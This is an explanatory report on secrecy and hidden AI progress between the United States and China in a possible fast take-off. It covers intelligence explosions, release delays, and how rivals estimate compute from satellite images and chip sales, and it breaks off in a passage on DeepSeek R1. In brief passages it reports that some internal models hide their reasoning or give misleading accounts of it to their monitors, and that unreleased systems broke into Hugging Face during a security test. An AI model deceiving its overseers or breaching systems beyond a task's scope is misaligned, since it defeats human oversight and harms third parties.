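# Hidden AI progress between rival states: information asymmetry, secrecy and the risk of war in a fast take-off

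## What is a fast AI take-off, and what would each side not know?

A fast AI take-off is a rise from roughly human-level artificial intelligence to far stronger AI within months or a few years. None has happened yet, and one may never happen. Scholars of war are interested in the possibility because the state that hosts the leading AI project could use that time to pull far ahead of a rival that sees little of the work. The rival would have to decide whether to wait, race or attack while guessing how strong the leader's programme was. The states involved are mainly the United States, whose companies build the most capable systems, and China.

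### How AI could speed up AI research

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all of them. Experts use both terms loosely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, defines AGI differently from paper to paper. The defence analyst Karl Mueller reserves the term for systems that can improve themselves, while the political scientist James Fearon uses it for both today's models and superintelligence. Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, makes an argument that does not depend on the term. Two governments could look at the same system and disagree about whether it is AGI.

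An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI. It could take AI quickly from AGI to superintelligence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how this would work. AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce, and a company can run many of them. Once such systems match experts at about today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. This workforce then builds better systems, which enlarge the workforce again. The loop can run through hardware or software. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a better algorithm can be used in the research almost at once, while better chips need factories and years of construction.

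Several things could slow the loop. Easy discoveries run out, experiments need computing power ("compute"), and models need data. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence preliminary and in places mixed, but think that years of progress could happen in months or less. If these limits hold, superintelligence could still arrive, but slowly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states and societies would then have time to adapt.

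A weak form of the loop is already running. At Anthropic, a leading American developer, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains had not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

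### Why outsiders might miss it

This process doesn't require a product launch. A company whose AI is good at AI research has an obvious reason to use it in its own laboratory before releasing it. A system that its developer runs but has not released is called an internal model. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing, because they use the relevant systems internally first. Anthropic chose to publish its figures, but existing reporting rules either cover internal use poorly or leave unclear exactly what a company must report.

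A gap between internal and public models already exists. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article for the news outlet Axios based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than any they have released. Outsiders have had glimpses of unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years. Unreleased OpenAI systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when they were supposed to be taking a security test. Outsiders learn from such glimpses that a strong system exists, but very little about how much stronger the next one is. The glimpses may also become rarer because, according to Mills, people at both companies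 are debating whether to keep frontier models (the most capable of their day) for internal use instead of releasing them.

A hidden lead is the part of one side's advantage that its rival cannot observe. Released products add little to it, because a rival can usually find a way to try them. A large lead can therefore have a smaller hidden part than a modest lead that is almost entirely secret.

### Companies, their government and the rival state

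The American government may be one of the outsiders. Private companies build the leading American systems, and until the summer of 2026 they also decided who could use the strongest ones. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a handful of partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar consortium called Daybreak. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other bodies get the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a shift of power from the technology companies to the government. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

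A government can control who receives a finished model without knowing what went on in the laboratory beforehand. The US federal framework for testing frontier models is voluntary. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but had still not published it on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. According to an Associated Press story that PBS News ran in November as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), a White House office had begun to receive informal reports from officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. The government evidently wants to know more, but how much it learns still depends a good deal on what the companies volunteer.

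Chinese observers may see little difference between an American-owned AI company and the American state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, DeepMind's superhuman Go program. DeepMind is based in London and owned by Google's parent company, and Chinese military researchers consistently treated its abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival that reasons this way may assume that Washington has knowledge and plans it does not have. A rival could also make the opposite mistake. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control and use an AGI that belonged to a private laboratory.

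The political scientist Sarah Kreps warns that because companies follow their own timetables and incentives, a competitive misstep by one of them could start an escalation that no government ordered. A government also cannot easily reassure a rival about work it does not understand.

Mueller describes China's AI effort as more centrally controlled, which might leave its government better informed. But Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

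### Four things a rival would want to know

A rival of the leading project would want to know how capable the project's systems are, how fast they are improving, what they could do militarily, and what the leader intends. Each question requires different evidence, and even the leader can answer only the one about capability with much confidence.

The leader can test its systems on any task it likes, but its knowledge of them is still incomplete. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI the way analysts count planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. Mills's sources add that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them. The rival must estimate what a private model can do from public models and leaks.

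Speed is harder to judge. A rival that knew everything about today's systems would still not know whether it had five years or five weeks to catch up. The leader knows its own recent pace, but its future pace depends on whether constraints continue to slow the feedback loop. Chan and colleagues find large gaps in the data on this. For instance, it is unclear whether the experiments behind software advances need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. If they do, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. A project could therefore fail to foresee either an explosion or a stall just short of one.

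Even the owner of an advanced AI cannot be sure of its military value. Fearon argues that a brilliant design for a drone swarm remains an idea until factories and thousands of small organisational decisions turn it into a working force. Some uses cannot be tested. An attempt to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once would happen only one time, under conditions that no one can rehearse, so the attacker could not reliably estimate its chance of success. Cyber operations depend less on factories, and Chan and colleagues name cyberspace as an area where a modest lead might become decisive.

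Patell and Guest explain why even the leading state may not know its own intentions. Standard models of signalling give each state a fixed "type", in this case its willingness to crush its rivals if it could. But governments change personnel, and officials who stay change their minds, perhaps most of all when dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held that kind of power. An American president could sincerely promise restraint and be wrong about what the White House would want two years later.

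Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or aims and the other does not. Capability is mostly private information, which a leader could in principle disclose. Both sides share much of the uncertainty about the speed of progress, military use and intentions, and disclosure cannot remove this shared uncertainty. It affects them differently, because the leader can wait to find out, while the rival may fear that it cannot.

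### What a rival might fear, and how it might strike

The most serious fear is that one state gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Experts disagree about whether AI could ever give a state such a lead. Rendall and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could do so very quickly. Patell and Guest think this is far from clear, because the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could tolerate. Fearon doubts that AI would free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object in *Against racing to AGI* that a state benefits from its strongest systems only while it controls them, and that an intelligence explosion makes loss of control more likely.

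The risk of war may depend more on what leaders believe than on whether they are right, as Mueller stresses. A government could go to war over an advantage that its rival could never have gained.

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. For example, a state might bomb a data centre because the models in training there might give its rival the upper hand in two years. A state launches a pre-emptive attack because it thinks the other side is about to attack, as when it sees the enemy fuelling missiles and fires first. Pre-emptive war may be lawful, but merely preventive war usually is not. Writers on AI often blur the distinction. Brundage, for example, uses "preemptive war" for an attack on a state that is still developing its AI. In a very fast take-off the two could be hard to tell apart, because a state that expects to be helpless within weeks has little more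 time to think than one that sees missiles being fuelled.

Sabotage, for example by cyberattack, is a less drastic option than bombing. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy called "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. They also predicted that states would behave this way.

### From a jump in capability to an attack

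In the feared path to war, one project's capabilities jump rapidly and much of its lead stays hidden. The rival cannot measure the lead, so it assumes the worst and races harder, sabotages the project or attacks. Kreps explains this worst-case thinking with an older theory of arms competition, in which states that cannot tell a defensive capability from an offensive one prepare for the offensive one. Unlike missiles, AI capabilities also cannot be counted. Brundage worries most about a state that believes its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Such a state could feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even on incomplete information.

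Secrecy affects every link in this chain. It hides the jump and more of the lead, and it deprives the rival of evidence that might have calmed it. The rival's reaction then gives the leader new reasons to conceal its work. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy, and Mueller lists concealment among the defences against a preventive attack.

War is not inevitable. Rendall and colleagues observe that policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, in which case a hidden lead would not provoke them. China might also be content to let American companies go first and then copy them. Mueller thinks this strategy would make an attack counterproductive and espionage a priority. A miscalculation, whether an attack or a failure to act, is a decision that a state would not have made had it known the other side's true strength or aims.

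A state may also attack without having misjudged anything. Rendall and colleagues think that a state would be especially likely to risk war if its rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. This is a commitment problem, because the leading state cannot bind itself not to exploit the power it will gain later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Verification, in which one state checks what another is doing or has promised not to do, could correct a false estimate of the leader's strength, but it could not show what the leader would do with that strength once nobody could resist.

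## How large could a hidden lead become?

A hidden lead grows with the time outsiders take to learn of a developer's new capability and with the progress the developer makes in the meantime. Suppose a company releases each model six months after finishing it. Outsiders are always six months of progress behind. If automation makes the company's research run five times faster, the same six-month delay hides thirty months of progress at the old pace, even though the company is no more secretive.

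Hidden progress, in months at the old pace:

| Delay before release | Research at the old pace | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| 9 months | 9 | 18 | 45 |

Multiplying the delay by the pace of progress gives the size of the lead only if the pace stays constant throughout the delay. If the pace changes, the lead is the sum of each month's progress. For example, three months at the old pace and three at five times that pace add up to eighteen months of progress at the old pace.

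Outsiders also learn of the acceleration late. Suppose the company's research jumps to five times its old speed on 1 January. Until the end of June it releases models that it finished the year before, and these improve at the old rate. The public pace starts to rise only in July, when the company is already ahead of its newest product by as much progress as it used to make in thirty months. A rival that judged the company by its releases would have seen no sign of the acceleration during the first six months.

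A rival thirty months behind would take thirty months to reach the leader's current position if it kept working at the old pace, or six months if its own research also ran five times faster. In either case, the leader would have advanced further by then.

### How long do companies hold models back?

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before it is announced. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep AGI secret for longer than that while they used it to automate their research. If so, the delay would grow as research sped up. If the delay grew from three months to nine and research became five times faster, the hidden lead would be fifteen times larger.

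This was one person's guess. Better evidence came out in the second half of 2026, most of it about Anthropic. In August the company described an internal model, Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company explained that it trains many exploratory models that it never intends to release. An unreleased model therefore does not prove a large hidden lead, because the next public model may be just as good. The size of a hidden lead depends on how long a developer has a capability before it releases any model with that capability.

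METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October and published scores for some of the unreleased systems. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported them in *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026). Model 4, which finished training in September or October, scored 178.6 on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many test results, while the public model Opus 5.5 scored 174.5. This four-point gap is hard to convert into time. On a similar index run by the research group Epoch AI, an eight-point gap between open and closed models has corresponded to about four months in 2026. At that rate, Model 4 would have been roughly two months ahead, but Anthropic's index may not use the same scale.

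Two months is much less than Mills's reporting suggests, since sources there described internal models as "far more powerful" than the public ones. Those sources may have had newer systems in mind. In early December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published charts with three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest release, according to Phoenix's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Test scores may also understate differences that researchers notice when they use a model every day.

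Nobody can measure the delay for the November model until a public model matches it. The same is true of any model, so a company that began to withhold its best work would look normal for the first few months.

Some releases are also incomplete. OpenAI said in September that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first give only trusted testers its most powerful cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A rival that bought access to the public version would have underestimated Astra's cybersecurity abilities, which might be the ones it most wanted to assess.

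### The lead that everyone can see

Released models are easier to compare than unreleased ones. Most available measurements compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. This is a reasonable proxy for comparing the United States with China, because the strongest closed models are American and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

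Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time that passed afterwards. Even 64 may be too many, because Moonshot had launched the model on 24 October, as the commentator 佘 (2026) notes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, and it was 53 days behind on that date.

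The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October, put China's GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model, six to seven months behind. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that Kimi roughly matched an Anthropic model from June on three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks).

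The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate. Chinese models may therefore be further behind than popular rankings show.

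All these comparisons leave out internal models, as Raschka acknowledges. The real gap, meaning the time between the leader first having a capability and the follower first having it, equals the public gap plus the leader's release delay minus the follower's. With a public gap of three months and an American delay of six, the real gap is nine months if Chinese companies release their models at once and three months if they also wait six. The evidence on delays described above comes entirely from American companies, so any figure for the Chinese delay is a guess. An American official who ignored that delay could overestimate the lead, and a Chinese official who knew only the public gap could underestimate it.

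Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model each side can run, and automated research depends on that number. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Even if their models were equally good, the United States could therefore have an automated research workforce about seven times the size of China's.

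### How fast is research going now?

Using the table above requires a figure for speed. In November, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought that other causes had probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

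If AI progress were twice as fast as before, Kokotajlo's three to nine months would hide progress that used to take six to eighteen months. That would be a substantial lead even without an intelligence explosion.

In its public report in August, Anthropic said only that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was compatible with both 1.97 and, say, 1.2, so outsiders could not tell whether a six-month delay concealed about seven months of progress or about twelve.

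### Could it go much faster?

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) calculates from METR's figures that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times faster. This is a bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times more productive, because research also needs computing power, and more productive staff can't fully make up for a shortage of it. All the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would rather have on its own than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

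Their methods produce dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods extend recent trends without including any further speed-up from automation, which makes them conservative in one respect. But some rely on employees' reports of their own productivity, which may be exaggerated. The forecasts have also moved abruptly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly changed. Even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. METR's report was the main reason for the shift, so if the true acceleration at Anthropic is closer to 1.3-fold, much of the case for 2027 weakens.

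Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research then keeps accelerating as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. If each takes 1.5 times as much work, twice the workforce finishes it in three quarters of the time. Starting from six months, successive doublings take 6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.5 months, so software becomes sixteen times as efficient in about sixteen months. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months, though in reality some physical limit would stop them. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the times lengthen to 6, 9 and 13.5 months, and progress slows down.

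Rendall and colleagues cite Toby Ord's *The dynamics of intelligence explosions* (2026) among the works on such self-reinforcing cycles. They call the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) perhaps one of the strongest pieces against the idea. Thorstad argues that ideas become harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance. For example, doubling the density of components on a computer chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

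The chip example is weaker than it looks, because density doubled about twenty times over that period, so the work needed for each doubling grew by only about 15%. An AI workforce that doubled with every improvement would grow much faster than that. Thorstad's point about slow steps is harder to answer. In chip research, budgets and laboratories grew along with the number of researchers. A software explosion would have to happen on a roughly fixed stock of chips, and a million AI researchers waiting for the same computers to run their experiments might achieve little more than a thousand would.

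New chips would help only slowly by comparison. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing power added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. That is fast for an industry, but too slow to allow years of progress in a few months if experiments have to grow in step with progress. The largest training runs, at least, do not seem to be the obstacle. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. That figure excludes the many experiments that came before each training run, where a shortage of computing power would slow progress.

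Todd suspected in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's jump with its Mythos model might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not repeat. This is less likely if the frontier models used as little compute as McCandlish says. But the cause could still be something other than automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A breakthrough of that kind speeds up progress without starting a feedback loop.

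Another reason for caution is that Epoch AI, a research group, concluded that AI could not yet automate its work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks from that work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). This is only indirect evidence about an intelligence explosion, because writing about AI is different work from building it.

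The result is compatible with METR's. AI can speed up a laboratory a good deal by writing code and running experiments while people still do the rest of the work. An intelligence explosion would probably require AI to do most of the rest too. If an internal model crossed this threshold, public models would keep failing the tests until it was released. There is decent evidence that the pace at one company has doubled, but the fivefold figure is still a forecast.

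### What would shrink the lead?

Theft could close the gap fastest. Lifland and colleagues think that if a superhuman AI researcher arrives soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. If a rival only found out that the model existed, the lead would be less hidden but no smaller.

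A thief could use stolen weights at once, but they would capture the leader's progress only up to the theft. If the leader's research runs at five times the old pace, the copy falls behind each month by what used to be five months of progress, unless the thief can improve it just as quickly. That would be difficult with a seventh of the computing power. A stolen recipe takes longer to use, but the thief can build on it. McCandlish's figures make the recipe the more worrying loss for the United States, because a country with far fewer chips could still carry out training runs of that size.

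A follower can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese developers of this, and three American security agencies have taken up the issue. 佘 replies that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even after Anthropic tightened its defences, and quotes Moonshot's explanation that the gains of the previous version, K3, came from a new architecture. This is good evidence that Moonshot does not depend on distillation alone, but it does not show how much earlier copying helped or whether the new defences worked.

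Distillation requires access to the stronger model's answers, so it can shrink the visible lead but does little to shrink the hidden one. A company that stops releasing its best models therefore keeps rivals from seeing what those models can do and from training on their answers.

Ideas spread more widely than models. Researchers publish papers and change employers, and competitors can learn from a release which goals are achievable, even if it does not explain how. Anthropic evidently tries to limit this spread. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Diffusion helps the two sides unequally, because a secretive leader can read what its rivals publish and share nothing in return. Diffusion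 also takes time, and the delay matters more when progress is faster. If a method takes six months to reach a competitor, the competitor is only six months behind at the old pace, but at five times that pace the method may be obsolete when it arrives.

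## What can a rival see from outside?

A rival can see the buildings that house AI far more clearly than the AI itself. It can photograph data centres, estimate chip purchases, read research papers, test released models, watch whom companies hire, and collect leaks or steal files. Most published estimates come from researchers who use commercial satellite images and public records. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, because they have spies and better satellites, but they face many of the same problems.

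### Buildings and electricity

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it needs so much power and cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The cooling equipment is the most useful of these. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity shows roughly how much computing it can support. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans in satellite images, estimates the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, and calculates:

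IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, its model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned it on the same data. Epoch AI more cautiously judges that four out of five estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Larger errors happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook one kind of cooler for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI also misses many sites, and in December 2026 its database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity.

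Satellite images are useful for catching false claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a site in the United Arab Emirates with its builder's announcements. In April 2025 the builder announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. Images are less useful once a building is finished, because little changes on the outside.

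American sites are easier to study than Chinese ones. Many local governments in the United States put permits online, sometimes with blueprints and the number of generators. In China, several of the largest data-centre landlords have never been publicly traded, and published estimates of the country's total capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Better lists of Chinese sites are appearing, including one from the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project that gave the addresses, operating status and computing capacity of 207 AI data centres (Washington Times, 2025).

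### A worked case: Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI. They began with satellite images of the site's three zones. The buildings look nearly identical, but those in the north zone have few cooling towers and so are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. That left four buildings, with enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computers.

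They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. Turning fans leave coloured ghosts in satellite images, and working cooling towers can give off visible water vapour. Cars outside one building were another sign. By 18 August 2026, three of the four buildings were in operation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site's entry in the database, also allows for empty racks. Reportedly, only about 76% of racks in the area are in use, so the entry reduces the 286 megawatts to about 216, including 170 for the three working buildings.

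Images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after their sale. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. The usual unit for comparing chips is the H100-equivalent, the peak computing speed of one Nvidia H100. A 910C has about 0.76 times the peak speed of an H100, so the 910Cs come to roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents. The 910Bs bring the total to 81,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

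Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At the two ends of the confidence interval, it would have about 3% or 12%, so the estimate is imprecise but good enough to show that Horinger is much smaller.

Such a survey measures only hardware, however. Cottier and Bye found Huawei documents suggesting that the servers are suited to training and running large models, but they could not identify the users. The same heat could come from an AI developer, a military laboratory or a thousand small businesses. A survey of Chinese territory also misses the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, or about twelve times Horinger's capacity.

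### Chip purchases

Analysts can also estimate a rival's hardware from chip sales, without finding the buildings that house it. These estimates work best as upper limits. For example, Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own 2028 supply of the high-speed memory its chips need, its output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Individual companies are harder to assess. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous sources, believed that DeepSeek and its parent company had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, including 10,000 H100s, which nobody could legally sell to China. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report from a Washington think tank,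 finds strong evidence that DeepSeek used many H800s, but notes that a company with banned chips would have good reason to hide them.

Even an accurate count of a rival's computing power would not show who is using it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing power unless sellers and cloud companies have to identify their customers.

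### Papers, test scores and released models

Papers reveal only the methods a developer is willing to share. CSIS found that American companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's published innovations and kept them secret. Someone who relied on the literature would have credited DeepSeek with those innovations and not known that American companies already had them.

A rival can test a released model directly, but testers still disagree about what the scores mean. CAISI (2026), a US government centre that evaluates AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months, while Raschka put the best Chinese model in early December three months behind. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference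 in performance at about 3 percent. These figures cover different models and tests, and a percentage can't be converted directly into months. A three-point gap can also mean twice as many mistakes, as when one model scores 97 out of 100 and another 94.

A good score can also mislead rivals about how capable the developer is on its own. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The evidence on Moonshot suggests that extraction cannot explain all of this progress, but to the extent that it does, test scores overstate how fast Chinese companies could advance on their own.

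The number of people using a model is another clue, because it suggests how much computing power the company needs to serve customers and how much it might have left for research. This works only for models that run on the developer's own service, because anyone can run an open-weight model privately. The committee found that much American use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track.

### Hiring, leaks and spies

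Recruitment can reveal a company's priorities. Sources at leading American laboratories told CSIS that they look for engineers with experience in high-frequency trading, who know how to get the most out of large computer systems. DeepSeek's parent company is a Chinese hedge fund with this background, so an analyst who followed such hiring might have taken DeepSeek seriously early on. Tracking Chinese researchers who returned from American universities would not have helped, because DeepSeek's technical team had trained almost entirely in China. Hiring will become a poorer guide as AI takes over more research, because a company could add the equivalent of thousands of researchers without advertising any jobs.

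Leaks can reveal information that satellites cannot capture. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing infrastructure, its training methods and Huawei's hardware in unusual detail. Outsiders still had to check his claims against technical papers and supply-chain data, since a founder can exaggerate or be wrong.

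A well-placed spy could obtain internal test results and plans, much as Soviet spies obtained American work on the atomic bomb. But such information goes out of date sooner when research speeds up. An agency that finds nothing cannot tell whether no secret project exists or its spies are in the wrong place.

The United States and China hide different things. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, note that Chinese companies share their progress openly while American ones keep their best capabilities private. American officials can therefore study China's models more easily than its data centres, while Chinese officials can study American data centres more easily than the best American models. If the leading project is American, China will find it hardest to judge how capable the most advanced models are, which is what it most needs to know.

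### Why software progress is so hard to see

Even if China knew the exact number of chips in every American data centre, it would not know what companies were using them for. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same data centre to experiment on models, train them and serve customers. Even for a well-documented American site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists Google DeepMind as the user but labels this "speculative".

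Heim and Huang estimated in January 2025 that AI companies typically use 60–80% of their computing power for deployment, which mainly means serving customers. If a company uses 70% for deployment and 30% for everything else, including research, it could double its research computing power by moving 30 percentage points from customers to research, without installing new chips. Customers might notice slower service or higher prices, but a satellite would not detect the change. Automated research makes the two uses even more alike, because an AI agent that runs experiments and a chatbot that answers customers can use the same model on the same chips.

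Better algorithms are even harder to detect. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that improvements in algorithms and model design roughly triple what a given amount of computing power can achieve each year. The top of Cottier and Bye's range for Horinger is only 1.7 times their central estimate, so an ordinary year of software progress would raise what Horinger could do by more than that margin of error, without changing how the site looks in images. If research ran five times faster, the same improvement would take about ten weeks.

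New hardware gives a rival much more warning than a better training method does. Horinger's sixth building was already under construction in August 2026, and Epoch AI does not expect it to operate until February 2028. A rival could watch it go up for a year and a half and prepare. With no such warning of a better training method, the rival would also find it hard to know when to carry out a threat to sabotage a project that had advanced too far.

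### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in a day, as investors worried that developers would need fewer of its chips.

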